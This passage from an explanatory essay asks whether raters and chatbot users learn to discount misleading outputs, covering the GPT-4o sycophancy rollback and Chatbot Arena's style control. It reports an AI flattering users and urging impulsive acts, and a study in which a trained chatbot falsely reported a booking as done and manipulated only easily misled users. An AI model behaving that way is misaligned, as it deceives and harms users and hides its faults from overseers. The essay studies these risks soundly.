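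The language models also saw up to eight labelled examples with each new pair. A model used this way doesn't learn from its own earlier mistakes unless developers retrain it or change its instructions or examples. If people labelled the examples before they learned to spot an error, the model may keep repeating their judgments. *Skywork-Reward-V2* also describes replacing some weaker models with newer ones, so a pool of machine raters can have turnover too.

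### Whether a changing pool can learn

A pool could learn despite turnover and new models, but only if its raters learned well before they left and before the model's errors changed. In the earlier numerical examples, a rater needed about 60 answers with ground-truth feedback, or about 550 without it, to recognise a misleading feature that appeared in one answer out of ten. In the lease example, the rater had a 73% chance of choosing the wrong answer before she discounted that feature and a 27% chance afterwards.

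The table combines these figures under the assumptions that raters learn all at once, that a newcomer replaces each rater who leaves, and that everyone has to start learning again when a new misleading feature appears.

| Feedback | Answers each rater judges before leaving | How often the misleading feature changes | Share of answers judged after learning | Pool's chance of choosing the wrong answer |
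|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1,000 | Never | 45% | 52% |
| No | 5,000 | Never | 89% | 32% |
| Yes | 1,000 | Never | 94% | 30% |
| No | 1,000 | Every 500 answers | 0% | 73% |
| Yes | 1,000 | Every 500 answers | 88% | 33% |

Without feedback, keeping raters five times as long makes a large difference only if the model's errors stay the same. A pool that gets feedback can cope with both turnover and a changing model. These numbers are hypothetical, and real raters would probably learn more gradually.

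In the first row, every rater who stays long enough learns, but the pool's average stays the same because newcomers keep replacing experienced raters. Even a drift check that used misleading outputs would show no change. A developer would have to track individual raters to see that they were learning.

Raters can also pass on what they've learned before they leave, for instance in a chat room like the one in Stiennon and colleagues' study. But someone has to recognise a new kind of error first, and researchers who rely on agreement may miss it.

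Expert raters could help when developers replace the model, because their knowledge of the subject stays useful even if knowledge of the old model's habits does not. For example, an expert who already knows that later clauses can restrict earlier ones doesn't need to relearn this from each version's mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends expert labels and fact-checking where raters prefer fluent wrong answers, and calibration tasks and periodic audits for annotator drift.

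Even if a pool learns, the model may not benefit immediately. Suppose all the Llama 2 raters had learned to discount confident quotation by the final three weeks, which supplied 45% of the comparisons. A reward model trained on the pooled data would still slightly favor the wrong lease answer, because raters would have chosen it about 52% of the time overall. For Llama 3, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data available in each round but used only the latest batches for direct preference optimisation, which needs no reward model. Labels from raters who had learned would have had more influence on that optimisation, because the latest batches would have contained fewer of their old judgments.

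## Votes and ratings from users of live products

People who use AI products for their own purposes can discover errors that hired raters miss, because they face the consequences. For example, a tenant who relies on a wrong answer about a lease will be billed for leaving early, while a rater who approved that answer may never hear of it again. This experience ought to make users better at discounting misleading outputs. Published data show some users objecting quickly to an obvious fault, but they don't show users as a group becoming harder to mislead.

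### What users learn and what their ratings record

The tenant may have clicked thumbs up as soon as the answer appeared, months before the bill. The developer's data still list that answer as approved, and the tenant is unlikely to go back and change the rating, so what the tenant has learned will probably affect only later ratings.

Users also choose their own questions, which affects how easily they can spot a wrong answer. People often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, so they can have trouble noticing mistakes. But a programmer who asks for code can test it by running it. In votes on the site Chatbot Arena from April to July 2025, about 26% of prompts involved coding and 7% involved maths, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*.

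Rating is also optional. Arena (2026), the same site under its current name, reports more than 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, or about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. Voters may differ from non-voters, and this can hide learning. Suppose all users at first approve 60% of the wrong answers they rate, and after some bad experiences half of them approve only 40%. If everyone rates equally often, the overall false positive rate falls to 50%. If the sceptical half rates a third as often as the others, it falls only to 55%. If the sceptics leave for another product, it stays at 60%.

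### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that users had seemed to like in testing. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The training included a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). It says user feedback can favor agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

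Before the launch, OpenAI had a small number of users try the new model in an A/B test, which compares two versions by users' ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The results were favorable. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy. The company launched the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

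OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on Friday, April 25, and users soon complained in public. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user wrote that the model gave people "absurd, unearned praise". Others tested it deliberately. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and got affirmations that celebrated hunger. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

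This could mean that users learned to discount flattery within days. Praise may be pleasant at first, but it is uninformative when a chatbot calls every idea brilliant. Users could also compare conversations online and see that the model praised everyone, which a rater working alone can't do. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, partly supports this interpretation. In it, the company says it relied too much on short-term feedback without fully considering how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, and promises to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

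But the people who complained may not have been those whose ratings had favored the model. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so if one in a thousand objected, half a million people would have been unhappy, enough for a very visible protest even if the average rating went up. OpenAI did not report in either of its accounts whether thumbs-up rates fell after the launch, or whether the same users rated the model lower the longer they used it.

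The episode is therefore good evidence that some users noticed a fault that did not show up in the aggregate ratings, but weak evidence that users in general had learned anything. Flattery is also much easier to notice than a missing clause in a lease, so users who object to flattery may still miss the clause.

### When only a few users are easy to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had studied this kind of training a few months earlier in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

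In one setting, the chatbot tried to make a booking, but its tool failed. The simulated user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot admitted it. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded. A real traveller would eventually find out, but by then the good rating would already be in the training data.

In another setting, only some simulated users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behavior. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from background details and to behave well with everyone else. Average ratings would hardly reveal this. For example, if everyone gave honest answers a thumbs up 70% of the time, but 2% of users gave misleading answers a thumbs up 95% of the time, a model that misled only those users would raise its average rating from 70% to 70.5%. The other 98%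 would never see the misleading answers, so their ability to discount such answers would not protect the targeted users.

The simulated users started each conversation afresh, so they had no chance to become sceptical. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated ratings did not represent real users in every setting. Their experiment shows what training can do when some users stay easy to mislead, but it doesn't measure how many real users are like that. They also used another model to filter out problematic conversations before training, which helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

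Evaluators have since begun to measure related behavior directly. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) lists a new index for AI agents whose measures include "deceptive completion", which presumably covers an agent that falsely claims to have finished a task.

### How Chatbot Arena separates style from the rest of a vote

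Visitors to Chatbot Arena write a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for one before learning the models' names. So a voter who has come to distrust a particular model can't mark it down by name, and can only discount answers based on their features. The site doesn't tell voters which answer was right, if either was.

To rank the models, the site fits the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes, with one strength score β for each model. "Style control" adds terms for visible features of the answers. With length alone, the formula becomes

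P(voter prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B + γz))),

where γ is the weight that voters give to length and z is a rescaled version of

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

Dividing by the combined length makes a 20-token difference count for more between short answers than between long ones. The fraction is about 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. Because γ and the β scores are estimated together, a model that wins partly by writing longer answers gets a lower β than it would without the length term.

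*Does style matter?* (2024), from LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena, introduced a way to control for style in the site's rankings by adding terms for features such as headers, bold text and lists. Controlling for style moved GPT-4o-mini down from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added terms for emojis and emotional tone. Voters tended to favor positive answers over neutral ones.

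| Feature | Coefficient, August 2024 | Coefficient, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |

If models A and B are equally strong and A's answer is one unit of z longer, the 2024 coefficient implies that voters choose A about 56% of the time.

Voters may be right to prefer longer answers, since a longer answer can be more complete. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which may make an answer both longer and better. Better models may also write more. In a blog post, Andy Liu (2026) predicted winners on Chatbot Arena from style features, without controlling for each model's strength. The coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14 when he looked only at closely matched models, so much of the apparent preference for length in his data was probably a preference for stronger models.

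A dislike of tentative answers may be more dangerous, because it rewards models for expressing too little uncertainty. In a preliminary draft, *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) found this dislike in Arena votes from 2024 and 2025. He also found that answers from OpenAI's and Google's models had grown more assertive over time. But voters also preferred models with high benchmark scores, so their votes partly tracked ability.

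### Whether the effect of style has weakened

If users had learned to discount length, the coefficient for length should have fallen. It was slightly lower in April 2025 than in August 2024, but only enough to reduce the longer answer's chance of winning from 56.2% to 55.9%. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the later regression also included tone and emojis, which could account for some of the effect attributed to length in the earlier one.

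LMArena, the company that later ran the site, has plotted the style coefficients over time and describes them as "fairly stable". This appears to be the only published analysis of how the coefficients change, and it is the most direct evidence available on whether voters are learning. It gives no sign that they are discounting style more.

But as with hired raters, turnover could hide learning by individuals. Voters might also have learned to ignore padding while long answers became more informative, which would leave the overall coefficient about the same.

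During this period, LMArena also launched a new interface, in May 2025, and the share of coding prompts rose. Recent votes came from conversations in more than 100 languages. Some apparent changes came from the analysis. For example, the share of prompts labelled as instruction-following fell largely because LMArena had switched to a stricter classifier.

Most voters may not see enough comparisons to learn much. On a similar site run by Scale AI, a data company, about 60% of participants voted on three or fewer comparisons, and those who voted on fewer than 20 cast 95% of the votes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that these voters also favored longer and more heavily formatted answers, although 89% of them had a college degree. They also favored answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they took the delay as a sign of more careful thought. By contrast, Caoui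 found that voters liked reasoning models less than their benchmark scores would predict, and attributes this to slower responses. Neither finding comes from an experiment that varied only the delay.

### The Llama 4 dispute

A developer can also tune a model to voters' preferences. In April 2025, Meta submitted an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to Chatbot Arena. After users raised questions about it, LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results, promised to also rank the publicly released version, and changed its rules. The site now lists only models that are generally available to the public, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

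The experimental version dropped in rank when Chen and colleagues controlled for style and tone. Voters had apparently rewarded those qualities, though this doesn't mean its answers were wrong or that it had misled anyone. As with GPT-4o, people who looked at the outputs and asked questions exposed a problem that was not visible in the overall scores.

More votes don't necessarily correct an advantage that comes from style. Critics had claimed that a developer could gain over 100 points by testing many versions privately and releasing the best. Arena replied that the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to win 51.6% of comparisons against an otherwise equal model, and that it would shrink to zero as new votes came in. That is true if the version scored well by luck, but a version that scores well because voters like its style will keep its high score as they continue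 to vote.

In July 2026, Arena also began using reward models trained on its users' votes to rank models, so those rankings will lag behind any change in voters' judgments.

### A regression that could detect learning

A better analysis would follow individual voters. For each vote, it would estimate

log-odds of preferring A = β_A − β_B + (γ_i + δn + λ_m)z + (κ + ρn)c.

Here γ_i is the weight that voter i gives to length at the start, n is the number of votes the voter has already cast, and λ_m lets the weight change from month to month for all voters. The variable c is 1 if only A is correct, −1 if only B is correct, and 0 otherwise.

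The two important coefficients are δ, which is negative if people give length less weight as they gain experience, and ρ, which is positive if they become more likely to choose the correct answer over the wrong one. Voters who selectively discounted length would produce a negative δ and a positive ρ. A voter who was getting tired and clicking at random would give less weight to both length and correctness, making both coefficients negative. Because each voter has their own γ_i, replacing trusting voters with sceptical ones wouldn't look like learning. A separate β for each model version would account for changes in the models' overall strength.

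No single person votes often enough to show whether experience weakens their preference for longer answers. If experience lowered the length coefficient from 0.25 to 0.15, the longer answer's chance of winning would fall from about 56% to 54%. Researchers would need roughly 6,300 early votes and 6,300 late ones for an 80% chance of detecting that drop, so they would have to pool many voters and compare each person's later votes with their own earlier ones.

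LMArena's release of 140,000 conversations allows only part of this test. The main fields it lists include an ID for each session but not for each voter. About 30% of votes came after the first in a session, and one session contained at least 118 votes, so the data could show whether voters give less weight to length as a session goes on. But the new interface gives both models the winning answer from the previous round as context, so later comparisons differ from the first in context as well as in the voter's experience.

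Correctness labels are harder to add. Voters write their own prompts, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* notes that different pairs of models almost never receive the same one. Someone would have to check the answers prompt by prompt, and many prompts, such as requests for a poem, have no correct answer. Maths prompts would be a sensible place to start. They account for 7% of the total, or about 10,000 votes, but only votes between a right answer and a wrong one would help to estimate ρ.

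Developers could run the same regression on hired raters if they kept rater IDs and the order of judgments. It might work better for them, because each hired rater judges far more outputs than a typical voter and the developer can include questions with known answers.
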